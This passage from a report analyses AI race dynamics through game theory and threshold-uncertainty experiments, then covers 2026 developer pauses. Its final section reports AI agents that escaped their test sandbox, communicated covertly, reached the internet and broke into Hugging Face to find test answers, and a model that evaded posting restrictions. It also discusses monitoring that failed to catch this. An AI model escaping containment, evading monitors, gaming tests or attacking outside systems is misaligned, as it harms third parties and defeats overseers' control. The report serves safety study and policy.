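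Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside a company could shorten or remove the lag. Amodei's proposal also includes such an evaluator. An evaluator with no power to stop anything would still make each firm's promise more believable to the other.

In the model, a hidden system creates neither profit nor risk until its release. Both assumptions are doubtful. A firm that uses its hidden system for research may extend its secret lead faster than it could in the model. But the risk of harm inside the company also gives the firm a reason for caution that is missing from the model.

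Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, but this does not necessarily conflict with the case for openness. The teams in their model learn how skilled a rival is and can respond only by taking fewer safety precautions, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how a rival is behaving and can punish it for speeding up. Ideally, an inspector would report whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how close behind it is. That may be difficult, since the same test results often show both.

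### Whether a worse disaster makes players stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, concludes, as seems natural, that two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence will become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. In the model, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused.

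A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Suppose a safe loss is worth nothing and there is modest uncertainty about who will win. The formulas then give these outcomes for different values of C, both for equal states and for a leader that would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice:

| Stable outcome | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
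| The leader pauses and the other races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Either both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four worlds Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. Trust is another stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader is confident enough of winning to be careful, while the trailing state sees cutting corners as its only chance of winning. But if the catastrophe is bad enough, a clear lead makes a mutual pause easier, because the leader pauses whatever its rival does.

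States also have more reason to pause when it is less certain who will win. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues present C, the cost of a disaster, as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, who never value a disaster below 0. The difference is mostly one of scale, since a high C affects preferences in the same way as low enmity, where teams mind less if a rival wins. The choices available in each model matter more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are equally skilled give up all their safety, because each can guarantee a win by being very slightly less careful than the other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state has only two options, and racing improves its chances without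 guaranteeing a win.

In this model, a state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" means something like careful development. It would be harder to persuade the two states to accept a moratorium that required both to give up superintelligence altogether.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In his model, first circulated in December 2025, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and the first player wins a prize V. Otherwise, both players suffer a loss D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are:

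first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player: −(1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first when the upper payoff is larger than the lower one. The expected loss from disaster appears in both and cancels, so the condition is V > I / π. The size of the disaster does not affect this threshold.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each player 100. A player will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Between those figures, players deploy even though they expect to lose, because they expect to lose more by letting the other go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the disaster cost 1,000, the lower figure would still be 12.5, but the upper one would rise to 262.5.

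Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't strike either. In the AI race he describes, waiting gives no protection, because the rival deploys instead and the disaster is just as likely.

That assumption explains most of his disagreement with Roussel and colleagues. Tan compares going first with going second, and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. In the example of countries A and B, this is like looking only at the rows in which B rushes. In those rows, A gains by rushing even when the risk is high. Tan's model differs in a similar way from a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a severe enough risk makes cooperation stable. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already in it.

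The models also differ on whether one player can reduce the risk by holding back alone. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has about an 18% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. Pausing therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, and if the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more than the better odds of winning that come from racing. In Tan's model, the second player cannot reduce the risk by holding back. Safety does improve with time, but Tan compares the two payoffs at the same moment, so the extra safety from waiting does not affect the decision.

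| Model | What each player chooses | Whether holding back alone lowers the risk | What a greater danger does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | To race or pause, once | Yes, a little | A costlier disaster leads from racing to pausing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Speed, at every moment | Yes, for the firm that is ahead | A higher hazard favours pacing |
| Tan | Whether to deploy first | No | A costlier disaster does not change when players move |

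Tan's assumptions fit best at the end of a race, when two rivals have equally dangerous systems ready and the prize for being first is overwhelming. They fit less well earlier. If the leader is a year ahead and stops, nobody will have such a system for about a year, and others can use that time to improve safety. The prize may also be less one-sided than Tan assumes, since followers can train cheaper models on the leader's answers.

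Based on the same model, Tan doubts that a limited disaster would make rivals cooperate unless it persuaded governments to change the payoffs. If an accident only convinces players that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, his threshold does not change. But an accident can also make a catastrophe seem more likely. If the chance of a safe system fell from 80% to 50% in the example above, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. A higher perceived risk can also turn a prisoner's dilemma between countries A and B into a stag hunt.

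Tan, Roussel and colleagues, and Armstrong and colleagues all find that rivals become more careful when losing the race is less bad. In Tan's model, a player has no reason to deploy first if the two sides will share the prize equally. For A and B at the higher risks, suppose B promised to share enough of its gains to raise the value to A of B's order from 0.4 to 0.7, and the value of a mixed order to 0.85. A would then need to be only 29% sure of B's restraint, instead of 57%. Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from global ruin, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller deposit would still help.

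### How people behave in a race

All these models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race in pairs, and included 338 of them in the main analysis. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

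People in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Their opponent's previous move mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply about 1.8-fold. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, and those ahead took fewer, though this result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

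That pattern resembles both a stag hunt, in which players copy the restraint or recklessness they see, and the Subversion world, where the player who is behind cuts corners. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. Because only the player who took the risk suffered the setback, the experiment cannot show how people behave when one side's gamble could ruin both.

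### A rival who does not believe in the risk

Some governments or companies may think the danger is imaginary. Suppose B believes that superintelligence carries no risk of extinction, and assigns the same values as A to the possible world orders, with the roles reversed. For B, rushing alone is worth 1.00, mutual restraint 0.70, a mutual rush 0.70, and being left behind 0.40.

B will rush whatever A does, so this isn't a stag hunt. It isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, because B gains nothing from mutual restraint, even under a perfectly enforceable agreement. B would dislike restraint if it also wanted the benefits of AI sooner. Carlsmith, who credits the point to Karnofsky, considers this situation worse than either game.

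Such a rival also changes what a worried player should do. At the higher risks, A needs to be 57% sure that B will hold back, so it should rush if it thinks there is more than a 43% chance that B is a disbeliever. Two governments that both fear the risk could therefore race because each wrongly suspects the other of dismissing it.

Fudenberg and Koh study this suspicion in their July paper, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whether because it doesn't believe in the risk or for some other reason. They consider a case in which a rational firm would always rather stop if its rival stops too. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what they expect of each other. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever,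 and halving the odds that a rival is the unstoppable type cuts that chance by roughly three quarters.

In this situation, better monitoring can make firms less likely to stop. If a firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for proof before stopping, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. A larger improvement restores it, because each firm can then count on the other to follow almost immediately.

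Believing strongly in the danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. Tan points out that a developer may fear a catastrophe and also think itself safer than its rivals. Suppose a player in his earlier example thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. It will now deploy once the prize is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5, and the worse it thinks a disaster would be, the sooner it will move. Both players may reason this way, though they can't both be the safer one. An outside comparison could help settle which one is safer, and would give the less safe player a reason to let the other go first.

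If evidence doesn't persuade B that the danger is real, others can still give it a reason to stop by penalising rushing. In the example, B gains 0.30 by rushing, whether or not A rushes too. A larger penalty, such as losing its supply of advanced chips, would make holding back the better choice for B. A could then hold back as well, provided that it trusted somebody to detect a rush and impose the penalty.

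## How uncertainty about the danger point weakens cooperation

Two rivals may both fear a disaster and still fail to stop because neither knows how close it is. Economists have studied this problem most closely in climate treaties. Warming may have a threshold beyond which it causes sudden, severe damage, such as the collapse of a polar ice sheet, but scientists cannot say exactly where that threshold is.

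Barrett (2013) found in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that countries can avoid a catastrophe fairly easily if they know the threshold and would lose enough by crossing it. If they do not know the threshold, cooperation normally collapses. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do makes hardly any difference.

### Ten players and one threshold

An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten players can pay into a common fund, and nobody gets a payment back. If the total falls short of a threshold, each player loses 20.

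Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 100, and nine players have given 10 each. The tenth will pay 10 to avoid losing 20. Every other player is in the same position, so none gains by giving less. In Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. But if nobody else gives anything, no player will pay 100 to avoid losing 20. The game is therefore a stag hunt with ten players, and a treaty helps them settle on the better of the two outcomes.

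If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150, each unit given after the total reaches 50 raises the chance of success by one percentage point. On average, that saves the giver 0.2 (1% of 20) and the whole group 2. Each unit costs 1, so the group gains from every unit up to 150 but each player loses by giving one, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The best joint plan is now for each player to give 15 instead of 10, because only a total of 150 is certain to be enough. But the players will give less than they would if they knew the threshold. Barrett finds the same for countries, which may want to cut emissions more when the threshold is uncertain and yet cut them less.

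A narrower range brings cooperation back:

| Where the threshold may lie | What one more unit saves its giver | What it saves all ten players | What self-interest recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 2 | 20 | Giving, if the others give |
| 90 to 110 | 1 | 10 | Either |
| 80 to 120 | 0.5 | 5 | Holding back |
| 50 to 150 | 0.2 | 2 | Holding back |

Giving saves the giver 20 divided by the width of the range, so a player gains by giving only when the range is narrower than 20. If each player stood to lose 40, the range would have to be narrower than 40.

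Uncertainty about the damage, unlike uncertainty about the threshold, need not weaken cooperation. If the loss of 20 is replaced by an even chance of losing nothing or 40, the average loss is still 20, so with a known threshold of 100 the tenth player still has good reason to pay 10. But this result assumes that the players care only about averages and agree on what the average is, so it does not apply to a rival who thinks there is no danger.

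### How large the damage has to be

Even in Barrett's theory, knowing the threshold is not always enough to make countries cooperate. In his main model, cutting emissions also reduces gradual warming, and each further cut costs more than the last. He gives an example of 20 countries that know they must make total cuts of 600 to avoid a catastrophe. Together, they gain from avoiding it if it would cost each of them at least 50. But a country that expects the others to do their share will do its own only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 421. If the cost to each country is between those figures, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

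Uncertainty greatly widens the gap between the loss that justifies joint action and the loss that would lead countries to take it. If the threshold may lie anywhere from 500 to 700, a loss of 100 per country is enough to justify a joint effort to reduce the risk. By Barrett's calculation, the loss would have to be about 4,700 for countries acting in their own interest to make that effort.

The prospect of a large enough loss could therefore lead countries to cooperate despite the uncertainty. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the possible losses from climate change are so extreme that almost any effort to reduce them is worthwhile. If that were right, Barrett writes, each country would do all it could without waiting for the others. In the ten-player example, players would give even with a range of 50 to 150 if each stood to lose more than 100.

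Governments might limit AI development without knowing where the danger point is if they feared that AI could cause human extinction, but they would have much less reason to if they expected a serious but limited disaster.

### Testing the theory on students

Barrett begins with an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which each student in a group of six received €40 and could pay some of it into a fund over ten rounds. If the group paid in less than €120, each player had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. Although the players knew the threshold, only five of ten groups reached it.

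The players could not talk to each other, and Barrett thinks a treaty would have solved their problem. Under his treaty, each player pays €20 and keeps €20. If one player withdraws, the other five pay only €84 in total. The player who withdrew must then pay the missing €36 or face the likely loss, and can expect to keep only €4 either way, so nobody gains by withdrawing.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then tested the effect of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups cooperated about as well when the size of the loss was uncertain as when it was known, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. The theory also predicts how narrow the range of possible thresholds must be for groups to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany in *On the Sensitivity of Collective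 Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). The study compared five versions of the game, two of which came from the 2012 experiment.

The students played once, in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and give them to the group. Every chip given earned each player €0.05, no matter who gave it. If the group gave fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and announced how much they meant to give, but their pledges weren't binding.

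An expensive chip costs the player who gives it €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so the theory predicts a dividing line at a range of 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In the ten-player example, where a unit costs 1 and returns nothing, the same formula gives 20.

| Threshold in chips | Average given by a group | Players who gave at least what they had pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
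| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 18% | 9 had no chance; 1 had a 7% chance |

Cooperation breaks down somewhere between a 10-chip and a 20-chip range of possible thresholds, as the theory predicts. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, the most generous group gave 139, one too few to have any chance of reaching it.

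The students were less selfish than the theory assumes. It predicts that nobody will give anything once the range passes the dividing line, yet groups gave 77 chips on average even with the widest range. Many players gave exactly ten, the number of cheap chips, and kept the expensive ones, without which the group could not succeed.

The players' pledges would have misled an observer, because the average pledge rose from 14.7 chips with a known threshold to 15.8 with the widest range, while the average gift fell from 15.1 to 7.7. In a questionnaire afterwards, players in the more uncertain games said they had pledged mainly to encourage others to give. A developer's promise to stop near a vaguely defined danger point may likewise be meant mainly to encourage other developers to stop.

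### Whether an early warning helps

If uncertainty about the danger point causes cooperation to collapse, better science might restore it. Researchers have looked for signs that a natural system is close to a sudden change, such as slower recovery from small disturbances. A test that narrowed down the danger point for AI might be similarly useful.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, examined what happens when a warning arrives partway through a game. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total payments fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. The players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

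Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, an unexpected warning narrowed the range for some of those groups.

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% | 30% |
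| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% | 70% |

The precise warning raised payments to about the level of the groups that knew the threshold. The vague warning made no clear difference. Groups with the vague warning paid slightly more than groups with none but had a slightly lower chance of success, because the warning ruled out the very low thresholds that an unwarned group might have met by luck.

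There is strong evidence that the precise warning raised payments, but weaker evidence that it prevented catastrophes. In the second half of the game, groups with the precise warning paid significantly more than groups without one. The chance of success rose from 42% to 61%, but this increase was not statistically significant. With only ten groups of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

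Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. Developers who stopped at the best estimate of the danger point would take the same risk.

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that scientists may need to know the threshold to within 10% to 30% for a warning to work. That figure should not be applied to AI, because how narrow the range of possible thresholds must be depends on what the players stand to lose and what it costs them to help. The warning that helped in Hurlstone's study left a range equal to 20% of its midpoint, while Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed with a range of only 13%.

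Measurements of AI are imprecise. METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Even if everyone had agreed that a model becomes dangerous at 40 hours, nobody could have said whether this one had passed that point. Uncertainty about where a model is on the scale weakens cooperation in the same way as uncertainty about the danger point.

A warning can also come too late. Barrett points out that signs of an approaching threshold appear only near it, when stopping is hardest and may no longer be possible. The signs can also fail to appear, or appear when there is no danger, and tests of AI models can go wrong in the same ways.

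### How the problem differs in AI

In the climate games, success depends on the total contributed, so one player can give more to make up for another who gives too little. In AI, one developer can cross the danger point alone, however careful nine others are. Barrett's treaty discourages members from withdrawing because any member that leaves has to make the missing payment itself. An agreement among AI developers cannot use that threat, because a developer that withdraws can continue its work.

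Development also earns money at every step until something goes wrong. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be any of the next 100 steps. Each step earns 1 for the developer that takes it, and reaching the danger point costs each of ten developers 20.

If everyone knew that the danger point was step 73, a developer would stop after 72 steps even without an agreement, because it would gain 1 and lose 20 by taking the next step. A known danger point therefore restrains AI developers even better than a known threshold restrains countries, as long as the developer that crosses it suffers too. If the harm falls on hospitals or the public instead, the developer may carry on even when it knows where the danger point is.

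Now suppose nobody knows where the danger point is. The first step has a 1% chance of disaster, an expected loss of 0.2 for the developer and 2 for the ten developers together. The developer takes the step because it gains 1 by doing so, though the group would be better off if it didn't. Each safe step leaves fewer places where the danger point could be, so the next step is riskier. A developer following only its own interest stops once 20 possible places remain, but it has only a 20% chance of getting that far without a disaster.

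Competition makes this worse, because, as in Tan's model, stopping alone does not reduce the risk if a rival carries on.

### When each developer judges for itself

The students all knew the same range for the threshold, but AI developers run their own tests, keep many of the results private, and may reach different conclusions about the same step. If they do, the most optimistic developer determines the risk for everyone.

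Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides on their own judgement. If the action is harmful and each of N people has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

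1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 67%. With ten developers, it would be about 89%.

In the model, everyone wants what is best for all, and their estimates are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, so harm can occur without anyone being greedy or reckless. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

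The 67% figure holds only if the developers make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that someone proceeds stays near 20%. Sharing a test therefore weakens the curse, but if the test wrongly shows that a step is safe, no developer will object. Commercial pressure strengthens the curse, because a developer that wants to proceed is more likely to persuade itself that a step is safe.

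Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Developers could share their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree, and the evidence may be dangerous to share. A developer could also require a higher estimated benefit before acting, because if it is the only one that wants to proceed, it has probably overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, the estimated benefits are typically off by 1 unit in either direction. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0, but in a group of four, each person should act only on an estimate above 1.

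They could also agree that no developer may take a step unless at least three of the five judge it safe. The chance of wrongly proceeding would then fall from 67% to about 6%. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still, but it would give each developer a veto. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless step, the group would block that step 67% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a pause that can begin only if every developer consents.

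### Why everyone must know that everyone knows

Suppose one developer finds convincing evidence of danger and tells its rival. Both now know about the danger, but that may not be enough for either to stop if stopping alone would leave it worse off. Each also needs to know that the other knows, and that the other knows this too, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how uncertainty can weaken cooperation. Its game can be retold with two developers, A and B, and a model that both expect to be harmless. If A's tests show that the model is dangerous, A's computer automatically sends B a warning. B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost, which happens to 1 message in 100. When the model is dangerous, each developer gains 1 if both stop. A developer that stops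 alone loses 2, and one that carries on neither gains nor loses.

If B receives no warning, it assumes that the model is harmless and carries on. If A sends a warning and receives no confirmation, either the warning or the confirmation was lost. The warning is slightly more likely to have been lost, because B sends a confirmation only if the warning arrives. A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B is carrying on. A would lose more by stopping alone than it would gain if both stopped, so it carries on too.

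Next, suppose B has received the warning and confirmed it but heard nothing more. B's confirmation is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's reply. If the confirmation was lost, A is carrying on because it never received it, so B carries on too. The same argument applies for any number of messages. Even after fifty confirmations, when both developers know that the model is dangerous, strictly logical reasoning still leads both to continue.

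Real managers would not reason like this. Most people give up such a chain of reasoning after a few steps, and managers who had exchanged two or three confirmations would probably trust each other to stop. But the beginning of the argument is realistic, because a company that has warned a rival and heard nothing back has good reason to hesitate before stopping alone.

How a warning reaches developers affects whether they can coordinate a stop. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other. The players can then coordinate without common knowledge, as long as messages seldom fail. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's game to more than two players and finds that coordination can still fail when they hold open meetings but never all meet together. An outside evaluator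 that gave its results to every developer at one meeting would do more for a joint stop than one that briefed each company separately.

A public warning would give all developers the same information, but this would solve only part of the problem. If the warning only placed the danger point somewhere in the next hundred steps, developers would still have reason to take the next step.

### From students to companies and states

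The experiments are a weak guide to how any particular company or government will behave. The players were mostly students with a few euros or dollars at stake, and they had equal resources. They also knew the exact range in which the threshold lay and that every value in it was equally likely. Nobody can give developers such a range for AI, and some developers doubt that a danger point exists.

Uncertainty about the danger point could make cooperation even harder. Barrett and Dannenberg review earlier experiments in which players took what they wanted from a shared resource of unknown size. When the uncertainty was very large, players tended to overestimate the size of the resource and take more. AI developers may similarly overestimate how far they can go before reaching the danger point.

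Other differences make the outlook for AI better. There are few frontier developers, and private and common interests conflict less in a smaller group. In the example with ten players, the group would gain from contributions that no member wants to make whenever the range is between 20 and 200 wide. With two players, this happens only when the range is between 20 and 40 wide.

Companies and states also deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to what others do. In Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game, groups with the widest range had almost no chance of success, but in the ten-round game of Hurlstone and colleagues, unwarned groups succeeded 42% of the time. The games differed in other ways too, so repetition may not explain the whole difference. The unwarned groups paid $101 on average, while the theory predicted about $11 for purely selfish players.

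The students had no way to punish anyone for holding back, but governments do. Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. This gives countries a reason to join whether or not they know where a natural threshold lies. He also jokes that a Doomsday Machine set to cause a catastrophe at a stated level of greenhouse gases would solve the climate problem, because everyone would know the threshold.

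A penalty can achieve the same result less drastically. In the example with a threshold between 50 and 150, a player who withholds one unit saves 1 and loses 0.2 in added risk, a net gain of 0.8. A penalty of slightly more than 0.8 per missing unit would make giving the full 15 worthwhile for every player. For AI, the penalty could apply to exceeding an agreed limit on training compute, which inspectors can measure, rather than to crossing a danger point that nobody can locate. The limit would have to be well below the lowest plausible danger point.

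## Developers that stopped work on their own

No agreement required any frontier developer to stop work in 2026, but OpenAI halted parts of its work four times and cancelled the release of a model, and Anthropic postponed training its next one. These cases show how developers act when they see a danger and no one else shares the losses from stopping.

### What the safety frameworks promised

In their safety frameworks, developers usually promise something like Karnofsky's tripwires, under which a developer has to wait if a model reaches a stated level of capability before the protections are ready. OpenAI's framework, first published in December 2023, requires stronger safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model rated Critical. After the events of summer 2026, OpenAI added a broader promise to respond to risk that the company itself judges unacceptable, if necessary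 by "slowing or stopping our development or deployment" of systems it cannot safeguard.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained a firmer pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument supports such a condition. A clear leader that stops gives everyone more time to improve safety. If two companies are level and one stops, the other still reaches the same point just as soon, and the more careful company has less influence over what happens next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument in November against stopping AI development altogether. In an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called a stop "both infeasible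 and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also thinks that safe AI is possible, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

But if every developer adopted this condition, none would have to pause in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company also has to estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that the lead is small.

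The condition also assumes that the danger comes from whoever builds a certain model first. But a model can do harm from its developer's own computers during training or testing, and then stopping helps no matter what rivals do. OpenAI faced this kind of danger in July.

### How long OpenAI took to recognise the July incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems, with fewer safeguards than in its products. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents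 also broke into four other services.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack partly to impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating. Most already had the expected answer but continued because they had read online that the test also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part in the attack.

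| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents brings down a shared service, and security staff begin to investigate |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents regain internet access and restart the message board |
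| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took 69 days to stop after the first message, about eight weeks after its own staff first saw something wrong, and nine days after the break-in. A team had seen the problem in May without needing a better test, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know that the message board existed or how much it mattered. They accidentally erased the board when they rebuilt the service, then restarted the tests.

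According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack when it asked the victim, Hugging Face, to cancel the stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is for the August version, which staff had improved using what they learned from the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

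METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their analysis is therefore an independent check on what the agents did during the attack, but not on the weeks in May and June when the company could have prevented it. Outsiders rely on OpenAI for that period, though its technical report was frank enough for Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) to conclude that the company had missed several warnings.

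### The pauses of 2026

The table lists OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay in November. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model receives rewards for good results.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | How long | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Unwanted actions while staff were using it | Staff access to the model | Work on its training and safeguards | Dates not given; over several weeks before the disclosure | New tests, further training and a monitor that can interrupt the model |
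| OpenAI: training after the Hugging Face attack | The attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Products, other research, smaller training runs | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and stricter standards for model behaviour |
| OpenAI: Astra, from 7 August | Test results | Internal work below a new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Varied; much was still paused on 18 August | Moving each project to a more secure set-up |
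| OpenAI: most capable models, September | An agent got round internet restrictions | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Security tests and work on less capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs after agents tried to break out in tests |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Public release | Development of later versions | Open-ended | OpenAI wanted a better balance between ability and unauthorised behaviour |
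| Anthropic: next model, announced 30 November | No incident, by its own account | Pre-training of the next model; general release of new frontier models | Safety and security work | At least six weeks for pre-training, to January | Enough progress on safety and security |

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier reinforcement learning. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

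OpenAI's first pause shows how a small failure can be hard to reverse. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During one test, it was told to post results only on the company's internal messaging service. After an hour of trying, it got round the restrictions and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work, as did Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing.

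Before restoring limited access, OpenAI put the model back into situations where it had misbehaved and checked whether a new monitor caught the misbehaviour. The monitor missed only actions that the company judged minor. On 20 July OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since staff had begun using the model again. The same day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company had learned to monitor long-running models when its employees used them, but had not applied this to its cyber tests.

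The stop after the attack was broad at first and then became much narrower. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI says it restored a more limited version fairly quickly and then decided case by case what could restart. It says the cost and delay to frontier research were great but gives no figure for them. It says the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitors.

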